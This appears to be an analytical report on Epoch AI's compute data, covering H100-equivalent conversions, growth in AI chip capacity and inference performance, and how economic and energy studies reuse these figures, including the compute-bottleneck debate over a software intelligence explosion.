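The GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so 1.5 million of them count as 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

The result would be very different with 4-bit numbers, which developers often use to run finished models. Each GB300 would then count as 7.6 H100s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a rack of 72 GB300s a 4-bit speed of 1,080 quadrillion operations per second, or 15,000 trillion per chip. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so its fastest speed is still 1,979 trillion operations per second.

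| Chip | Sold by end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.9 million | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
| GB300 | 1.5 million | 3.8 million | 11.4 million |

Using 4-bit speed for only the GB200 and GB300 would raise the world total from 20 million to about 32 million H100-equivalents. The two chips are equally fast with 8-bit numbers, but the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

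Epoch AI has previously changed the number format it uses to define H100-equivalents. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) defined them by 16-bit speed. The change makes no difference for a chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A chip that is equally fast with both would count for half as much under the current 8-bit definition, so the 2024 company estimates may not be directly comparable with newer ones.

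The conversion also separates growth in the number of chips from growth in their speed. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in one quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 per TPU. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU was about 21% faster than in the previous quarter.

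### Two growth rates for world capacity

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024.

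Emberson describes the 3.3× as growth in total capacity, which suggests that one rate is for all the chips in the world and the other for new ones. But Emberson also fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The main difference is the period. Sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. One year at 6× and two at 2.5× give an average of:

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3

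A line fitted to those three years would give about 3.1×, because it puts less weight on growth at the ends of the period. That is still within the 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× reported in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Emberson's findings.

Total capacity really can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge. Suppose companies sold one unit of computing power in 2022 and none before:

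| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total sold | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

Epoch AI's estimates are similar, with the total tripling in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7×.

For forecasts, 2.5× a year is a better starting point than 3.3×, because the 2023 surge is over. Over three years, growing at 3.3× gives 2.3 times as much computing power as growing at 2.5×. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart and colleagues note that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

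### Why rated speed is a poor guide to inference

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and stores intermediate results in a cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips read the model's parameters and the cache from memory but do relatively little arithmetic.

Epoch AI worked out how long it takes to read the parameters of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. In a 4-bit format, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200s can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. One read can serve many users, but each user's cache takes additional time to read.

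Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Reading from memory takes about 920 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes at most 150 milliseconds. The chips can do both at once, so the memory reads determine how long the job takes, and doubling the rack's FLOP/s wouldn't make it faster. Arithmetic becomes the limit at around 870 users, by Epoch AI's calculation.

AI agents need even more memory. A coding agent repeatedly returns to the same long conversation, and keeping its cache means the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text each time. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius on eight B300 chips. When the chips could store caches only in their own memory, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage raised output 3.7-fold with the same chips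 and the same rated speed.

Links between chips matter because a group of connected chips can share one copy of the model. GB300s and B300s have essentially the same silicon, but GB300s are connected in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. At 8 terabytes per second per chip, reading one copy of Kimi K2.6 from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds in a group of 72 and 7.8 milliseconds in a group of eight.

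| Output speed per user | Time per token | Share spent reading the model, 72 chips | Share spent reading the model, 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens per second | 28.6 ms | 3% | 27% |
| 100 tokens per second | 10 ms | 9% | 78% |

The remaining time is available for users' caches. By this simple calculation, each chip in the large group could serve 1.3 times as many users at the lower speed and 4.2 times as many at the higher one. The calculation ignores communication delays between chips, which would reduce the large group's advantage.

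### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to account for these limits. Li's colleague Erdil (2025) had already included them in a model of inference in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Erdil used the model to search for the arrangement of chips and number of simultaneous users that gave the fastest output at a given cost.

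Nexithon Technologies reports that the index estimates how much work each chip can do on a fixed workload and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. Fixing the workload matters because a system that serves more users at once answers each of them more slowly. In one test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 simultaneous requests than with five, but each user received tokens at a fifth of the speed.

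On the agentic workloads in the index, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its rated speed is 2.5 times as high. It also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, almost entirely because GB300s run in larger groups of linked chips.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated world capacity by combining the index with chip-sales data. By this estimate, capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, doubling every 5.5 months, compared with 2.6× growth and a doubling time of 8.7 months when capacity is measured by 8-bit speed.

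The difference comes from the changing mix of chips. Suppose older chips provide one unit of inference capacity per H100-equivalent and newer ones provide ten. If the newer chips' share of H100-equivalents rises from 20% to 44% in a year, average inference capacity per H100-equivalent rises from 2.8 to 5.0 units, or 1.8-fold. Growth of 2.6× in H100-equivalents then becomes growth of 4.6× in inference capacity. The two rates converge once nearly all chips are the newer ones, unless the next generation also improves more at inference than in rated speed.

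In May 2026, Epoch AI expected inference capacity to grow 3.4× a year, in line with computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1× a year, but staff found that this made little difference in their model. The model covered only two closely related chips and assumed that every prompt was processed in full. It therefore left out most of the gap between old and new chips, and probably much of the benefit that agents get from caching.

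The index corrects a convention rather than an error in the records, so checking datasheets or chip counts wouldn't have revealed the problem. Finding it required comparing the H100-equivalent with the work chips do.

The new index still depends on the old sales data and can magnify their errors. Epoch AI's sales model undercounted Blackwell chips by about 15%, judging by shipments Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed. Huang's numbers give a total 8% higher than Epoch AI's if a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, and 17% higher if it counts as 25.

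### Series that still use the old unit

Most capacity figures are still in H100-equivalents:

| Series | Published figure |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | About 20 million by the end of 2025 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | Growth of 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| TPUs shipped by Broadcom | 2 million in one quarter of 2026 |
| Chips owned by Google | About 5 million at the end of 2025 |
| Computing capacity used by OpenAI | 1.74 million at the end of 2025 |
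| Largest data center | Doubling every seven months since August 2024 |

The old H100-equivalent unit is reasonable for the largest data center if readers want to know how big a training run the site could support. It suits *AI Chip Users* less well because Epoch AI includes inference in those estimates, and two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ severalfold in how many agents they can serve.

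Forecasters outside Epoch AI also use H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world total will grow 2.25× a year from March 2025 and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At that rate, the total would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 20 million. The forecast also describes rated speed as a "strong proxy" for inference compute, which was a safer assumption in early 2025, before Nvidia had sold many GB300s.

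### Measurements on real hardware

Outside tests are good evidence that rated speed is misleading. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark of AI chips, and publishes the code and logs behind each result. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, its AgentX test uses recorded coding sessions, including the pauses and the smaller agents that a main agent starts. The text is synthetic, but the lengths and timing come from real sessions. SemiAnalysis runs the full set of tests on more than 1,000 chips.

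A GB200 and a GB300 count as the same number of H100-equivalents, but SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth and only 1.5 times the memory and 4-bit speed, but the extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement that didn't fit on the GB200. The 2.83 ratio is the largest in the test, at 27 tokens per second per user, and isn't typical.

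The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can support at an acceptable response speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia also published AgentX results for these two chips.

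| Basis of comparison | GB300 compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 8-bit speed | H100 | 2.5× per chip |
| Epoch AI's index | H100 | 25× per chip |
| Artificial Analysis | H200 | 41× per chip, 24× per megawatt |
| AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | up to 15× per megawatt |
| AgentX with Kimi K3 | H200 | up to 80× per megawatt |

All the tests support Epoch AI's conclusion that rated speed understates the improvement, but the size of the improvement varies widely between them. It depends heavily on the model, since a larger one leaves less memory for caches. A single index for all agentic work is therefore only a rough average, and the 4.6× growth rate could change noticeably with a different workload. Nvidia also has an interest in the results and maintains the software that generates the test load for AgentX.

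These benchmarks aren't fully independent of Epoch AI's work, because its staff used 111 InferenceX runs to calibrate the May model. They found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The benchmarks also don't show how many chips exist, so estimates of world inference capacity still need the sales data.

### Checking the growth of training compute

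Hardware figures share a curator and chip specifications with the training-compute records, but most of their raw evidence is different. The main growth rates are:

| Series | Growth per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× | Papers and reports about models |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | The same models database |
| Computing power of chips sold | 3.3× since 2022, 2.5× since 2024 | Revenue and shipments |
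| Largest data center | 3.3× | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | Disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | Reported finances |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Testimony by its president |

If the largest runs used a constant share of new chips at constant utilization, their compute would grow at the growth rate of chip sales multiplied by that of run length. With chip sales growth since 2022 (3.3× a year) and run length growth of 1.4× a year, the result is 4.6× a year, which fits the published trend well. With chip sales growth since 2024, the result is 3.5×, below Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6×. Growth of 5× would then require the largest runs to use a growing share of new chips.

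The 1.4× estimate isn't independent, though, because Epoch AI derived it from 38 language models in the same database, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. If staff overestimated how long recent runs lasted, both growth rates could be too high and still appear to agree.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because beyond about nine months a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that limit around 2027. If the other factors kept growing at the same rate, training-compute growth would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The predicted limit relies on estimates of algorithmic progress and chip prices that Epoch AI made partly from its own databases.

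World chip sales are only a weak check on compute estimates for individual models. At 40% utilization, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform 4×10^29 FLOP in a year. That is 800 times the estimate for Grok 4, so even a very large error in that estimate would be consistent with the world total.

Data on a single site are more useful. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025. If xAI trained Grok 4 there and used the whole site for nothing else until the release in July, the site could have performed about 3×10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization. That rules out the upper part of Grok 4's official range, which extends to 1.6×10^28. It doesn't narrow the lower part, because xAI could have used far less of the site.

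A developer's total compute limits how long its largest training run can grow faster than that total. GPT-4.5's training would have taken about 8% of a year's compute from the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024. If the largest run grew 10× a year while total compute grew 4×, it would need all of OpenAI's chips in less than three years. At 5× a year, that would take 11 years. The comparison makes sustained growth of 10× a year very unlikely but can't distinguish 5× from 4×. It also can't rule out that the largest runs stopped growing, since developers also use their chips for research and inference.

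Spending is even harder to convert into training compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If the computing power that a dollar buys rose 1.49×, as in Epoch AI's series for chips, OpenAI's compute would grow 4.5×. But rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for the same computing power, its compute would grow only 2.3×. The same assumptions give 3.1× to 6× for Anthropic. Both ranges are compatible with training compute growing 5× a year or much more slowly.

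An error in a chip's specifications could affect both sides of these comparisons. If Epoch AI's database listed the H100 as 10% faster than it is, hardware-based compute estimates for models trained on H100s would be 10% too high, and every other chip would count for 9% fewer H100-equivalents. This is one of the least worrying shared errors, because anyone can check the listed figures against the manufacturer's datasheet.

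## Economic and energy studies that take the figures as inputs

Economists and environmental scientists also use Epoch AI's records, usually combined with other data. One 2025 study used them to estimate whether extra research labor could make up for scarce compute, and another used them to estimate the energy use and carbon footprint of AI training. Both had to fill large gaps in the records with assumptions.

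### Whether research labor can replace compute

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the best objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a shortage of compute would hold research back however much labor AI systems supplied. Forethought doubts this because it expects labor to replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found one input can replace another in other fields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute in AI research.

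Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company increases its research compute per employee by σ%. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case extra labor achieves little without extra compute.

In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

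F is research effort, which combines labor and compute, and θ is a constant. A low λ means that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders new progress. With fixed hardware, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
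| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because algorithms would then improve explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers.

### Data on four companies

To estimate σ, they fitted this equation to yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with a separate constant for each company:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

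The listed periods add up to 25 company-years, but the main regressions use 27. The longest period is DeepMind's, from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook and include employees who don't do research. Wages come from financial statements where those exist, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu used Epoch AI's data for two inputs to their equation. They calculated the price of compute from Epoch AI's chip rental rates, and each company's yearly training compute by adding up Epoch AI's figures for the models it released that year. For a year without a major release, they carried forward the previous year's value. Nobody had yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That ratio comes from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training. Epoch AI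 notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

The resulting estimates of research compute are far too low. If GPT-4o was the only large OpenAI model counted for 2024, the method gives 1.3×10^25 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, that would have cost about $18 million, not $1 billion. But an error that multiplies every company's research compute by the same factor only changes the constant in the equation, so it doesn't affect σ.

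### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated that number by dividing research compute by training compute, and added training compute to the equation as a control. The two versions give opposite answers:

| Data and method | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
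|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A simplified example shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5× a year, while its staff and the ratio of wages to compute prices both grow 1.5×. Compute per employee then grows 3.3× a year, much faster than the relative price, so the two look like substitutes:

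σ = ln(3.3) / ln(1.5) = 3.0

In the experiments version, each experiment has to grow with the largest models, so its cost relative to wages rises 3.3× a year. The number of experiments never changes, because of the fixed ratio, so experiments per employee fall by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the two look like complements:

σ = ln(1.5) / ln(3.3) = 0.34

The main question is therefore whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models or can learn enough from small ones. The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu note that the compute version has better data, but they also argue that if it were correct, adding training compute as a control shouldn't have changed its result. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because their research compute is training compute divided by three. The same numbers are therefore on both sides of the equation, and the control would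 probably change the result even if the compute version were correct.

### If the research ratio changed over time

The fixed ratio is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Denain and Wu, whose second author also co-wrote the elasticity study, put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so the company spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute, 28 times the assumed ratio. If the ratio really was a third in 2016 and rose steadily to that level, the example changes as follows:

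| Ratio of research to training compute | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| Rises 28-fold over eight years | 4.0 | about 0 |
| Falls 28-fold over eight years | 1.9 | 0.68 |

Neither version's estimate crosses 1, and a rising ratio moves the two estimates further apart. Carrying values forward has even less effect. If the company released a major model only every second year, the fitted growth of its training compute over six years would be 4.4× instead of 5×, and the two estimates would be 2.6 and 0.38. The study's overall conclusion, that the answer depends on how AI research works, holds despite both errors.

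The case for substitution is more sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. With a different price calculation, the compute version's estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from it. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the result as qualitatively similar. If Epoch AI overrated the speed of newer chips, growth in compute and the fall in its price could both look too fast, which would pull the compute version's estimate toward 1.

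### Energy estimates from the models database

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, started with 897 notable models from Epoch AI's database. To estimate energy use, they needed the chip-hours each model took to train. For 131 models, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time. For another 103, they used the compute figure:

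Chip-hours = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × 0.27)

The 234 models make up 26% of the database, and just over half of them are language or speech models. The researchers then added chip specifications from a separate dataset, along with assumptions about servers, cooling, electricity and hardware production.

The 27% utilization figure comes from 100 models whose chip-hours could be calculated both ways. The two results match closely (R² of 0.98), partly because Epoch AI's staff calculate some compute figures from chip-hours. Converting those compute figures back to chip-hours can also distort the original number. For ImageGPT, dividing by 27% instead of Epoch AI's assumed 30% would turn the reported 2,500 V100-days into 2,778.

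Morand and colleagues found that the energy use and carbon footprint of training grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025. Their regression implies that energy use grew 1.37× a year if they used natural logarithms or 2.06× if they used base 10, but they don't specify which in the appendix. Hardware production accounted for an average of 23% of the carbon footprint and nearly all of the metal depletion.

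They also tested utilizations of 20% and 35%, and the trend barely changed with either. They report that the higher value shortened training by 16.5% on average and the lower one lengthened it by 10.2%, but these numbers appear to be swapped. Dividing by 0.35 instead of 0.27 reduces chip-hours by 23%, and dividing by 0.20 raises them by 35%. The change affects only 44% of the models, so the averages should be roughly −10% and +15%.

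### Epoch AI's power formula

Epoch AI estimates the power draw of training runs separately:

Power = facility overhead × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

Based on Google's disclosures, the facility overhead falls from 1.23 in 2009 to 1.08 in 2025. Epoch AI calculated the server overhead from one Nvidia server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts in total, while the chips are rated at 700 watts each:

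10,200 / (8 × 700) = 1.82

Runs on a single chip have a factor of 1, so a run on two chips appears to use 3.6 times as much power as a run on one. Epoch AI uses the H100 value for all other runs, whatever the hardware. Its justification is that the average factor across the hardware in its database was almost the same, at 1.79 in May 2025.

Morand and colleagues arrived at a much lower server overhead for GPT-4. They used 57 million A100-hours, which is what 25,000 chips would take in 95 days, and estimated that the servers consumed 27.4 gigawatt-hours. That is 481 watts per chip, or 1.2 times an A100's rated 400 watts. With Epoch AI's facility overhead of 1.10 for 2023, the choice of server factor changes GPT-4's figures like this:

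| Server factor | Power draw | Energy over 95 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82, from the H100 server | 20.0 MW | 45.6 GWh |
| 1.79, average across hardware | 19.6 MW | 44.8 GWh |
| 1.20, implied by Morand and colleagues | 13.2 MW | 30.0 GWh |

The energy column assumes the hardware ran at maximum power throughout, so it would probably overstate energy use even with correct factors. Morand and colleagues assume a facility overhead of 1.2, so their own total is 32.8 gigawatt-hours. Two published methods can therefore give energy estimates that differ by more than a third for the same training run, even when they agree on the number of chip-hours.

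The disagreement over server power hardly affects estimates of training costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up 2 to 6% of the cost of training the key models they studied, so lowering the server factor from 1.82 to 1.2 would cut a model's estimated energy use by a third but its total cost by only about 1 to 2%. The factor affects growth rates only when it rises from 1 to 1.82, as developers move from single chips to clusters. Even if all training had made that shift between 2013 and 2025, it would have added only about 5% a year to the measured growth in power.

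### Whether the energy conclusions hold

Rising utilization is a more serious problem for the energy trend, because Morand and colleagues apply the same 27% to old and new models. If utilization rose throughout the period at Epoch AI's estimated 1.1× a year, they overestimated the chip-hours of newer models relative to older ones. Correcting this for the 44% of models whose chip-hours were derived from compute would lower energy growth from 1.37× to 1.31× a year, or from 2.06× to 1.98×, but training energy would still be rising exponentially.

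Their claim that cleaner electricity can't stop the growth in carbon emissions is also fairly robust. They simulated cutting the carbon intensity of electricity by 25% a year from 2019 and found that the footprint of new models still rose. By 2025, a kilowatt-hour would produce 18% as much carbon as in 2019, but emissions from making the hardware would remain. If the long-run trend in the carbon footprint held after 2019 and hardware production kept its average share of that footprint, the total would still grow at least 1.18× a year, or 1.13× with the utilization correction.

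Individual footprints are much less reliable. The study estimates 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide for BLOOM, while published figures range from 50 to 80 tonnes. The gap arises mainly because the researchers assumed the wrong electricity mix. Their estimate of 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 is close to an earlier one of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, but the earlier estimate leaves out hardware production, and both may rest on the same leaked chip-hours.

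Morand and colleagues' weakest evidence is on better software. They measure software efficiency as training compute per parameter, which they expected to fall as algorithms improved. By the usual counting rule, compute per parameter is six times the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on more data looks less efficient, even if it performs as well as a much larger one. Training grew despite better hardware, which is consistent with a rebound effect, where efficiency gains encourage more use, but the data don't establish that the efficiency gains caused the growth.

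### Uncertainty lost in reuse

Epoch AI's confidence labels didn't carry over into either study's published ranges:

| Source of uncertainty | Whitfill and Wu | Morand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recorded compute | Independent random noise | Left out |
| Years or models without data | Previous year's value | Model excluded |
| Assumed ratio or utilization | Fixed at one third | Tested at 20% and 35% |
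| Unclear chip type | Part of the noise in prices | Shown as a range |

Whitfill and Wu chose the amount of noise themselves and drew it separately for each variable, so their wider standard errors account for unrelated mistakes but not for a fault that all the records share, such as missing figures for recent closed models. The ranges in the energy study reflect only the uncertainty from ambiguous chip names and from models made in several countries. Morand and colleagues describe 74% of the entries they used as mostly high quality. That share seems to include "Likely" records, whose compute can be wrong by a factor of 10. Of the 230 models with both a compute figure and a chip type, only 122 were "Confident".

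Papers that cite these results leave out more of the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute and research labor are strong complements, but doesn't mention that their other version gave the opposite result. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explaining that compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion only if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, and calling for more data. But they give neither estimate of σ and don't mention the fixed ratio, so readers can't tell how limited the "limited available data" are.

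*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports more of the uncertainty in its estimates of r, the ratio that determines whether progress accelerates. Its central estimates for three fields of AI, based on numbers of research papers, range from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers, so the inputs in this estimate don't come from the model records. Spending grew about 3.7× a year and staff 2.3×, while algorithmic efficiency grew an assumed 3×. With compute accounting for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. If only labor can grow, r falls to a third of that, or 0.32. The efficiency figure still comes from the kind of study that depends on shared compute data, but the labor-only r would stay below 1 even if that figure were far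 too low. It would be 0.52 if efficiency grew 6× a year, and would reach 1 only at about 30× a year.

The timeline from Chan, Winter and colleagues is more sensitive. Using the average parameters from the paper-based estimates, they calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months after full automation. They take an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months from Ho, Denain and colleagues but leave out that study's wide intervals, so their 17-month estimate has no range. With the 8.4-month doubling time from the earlier study of language models, the same calculation gives 32 months.
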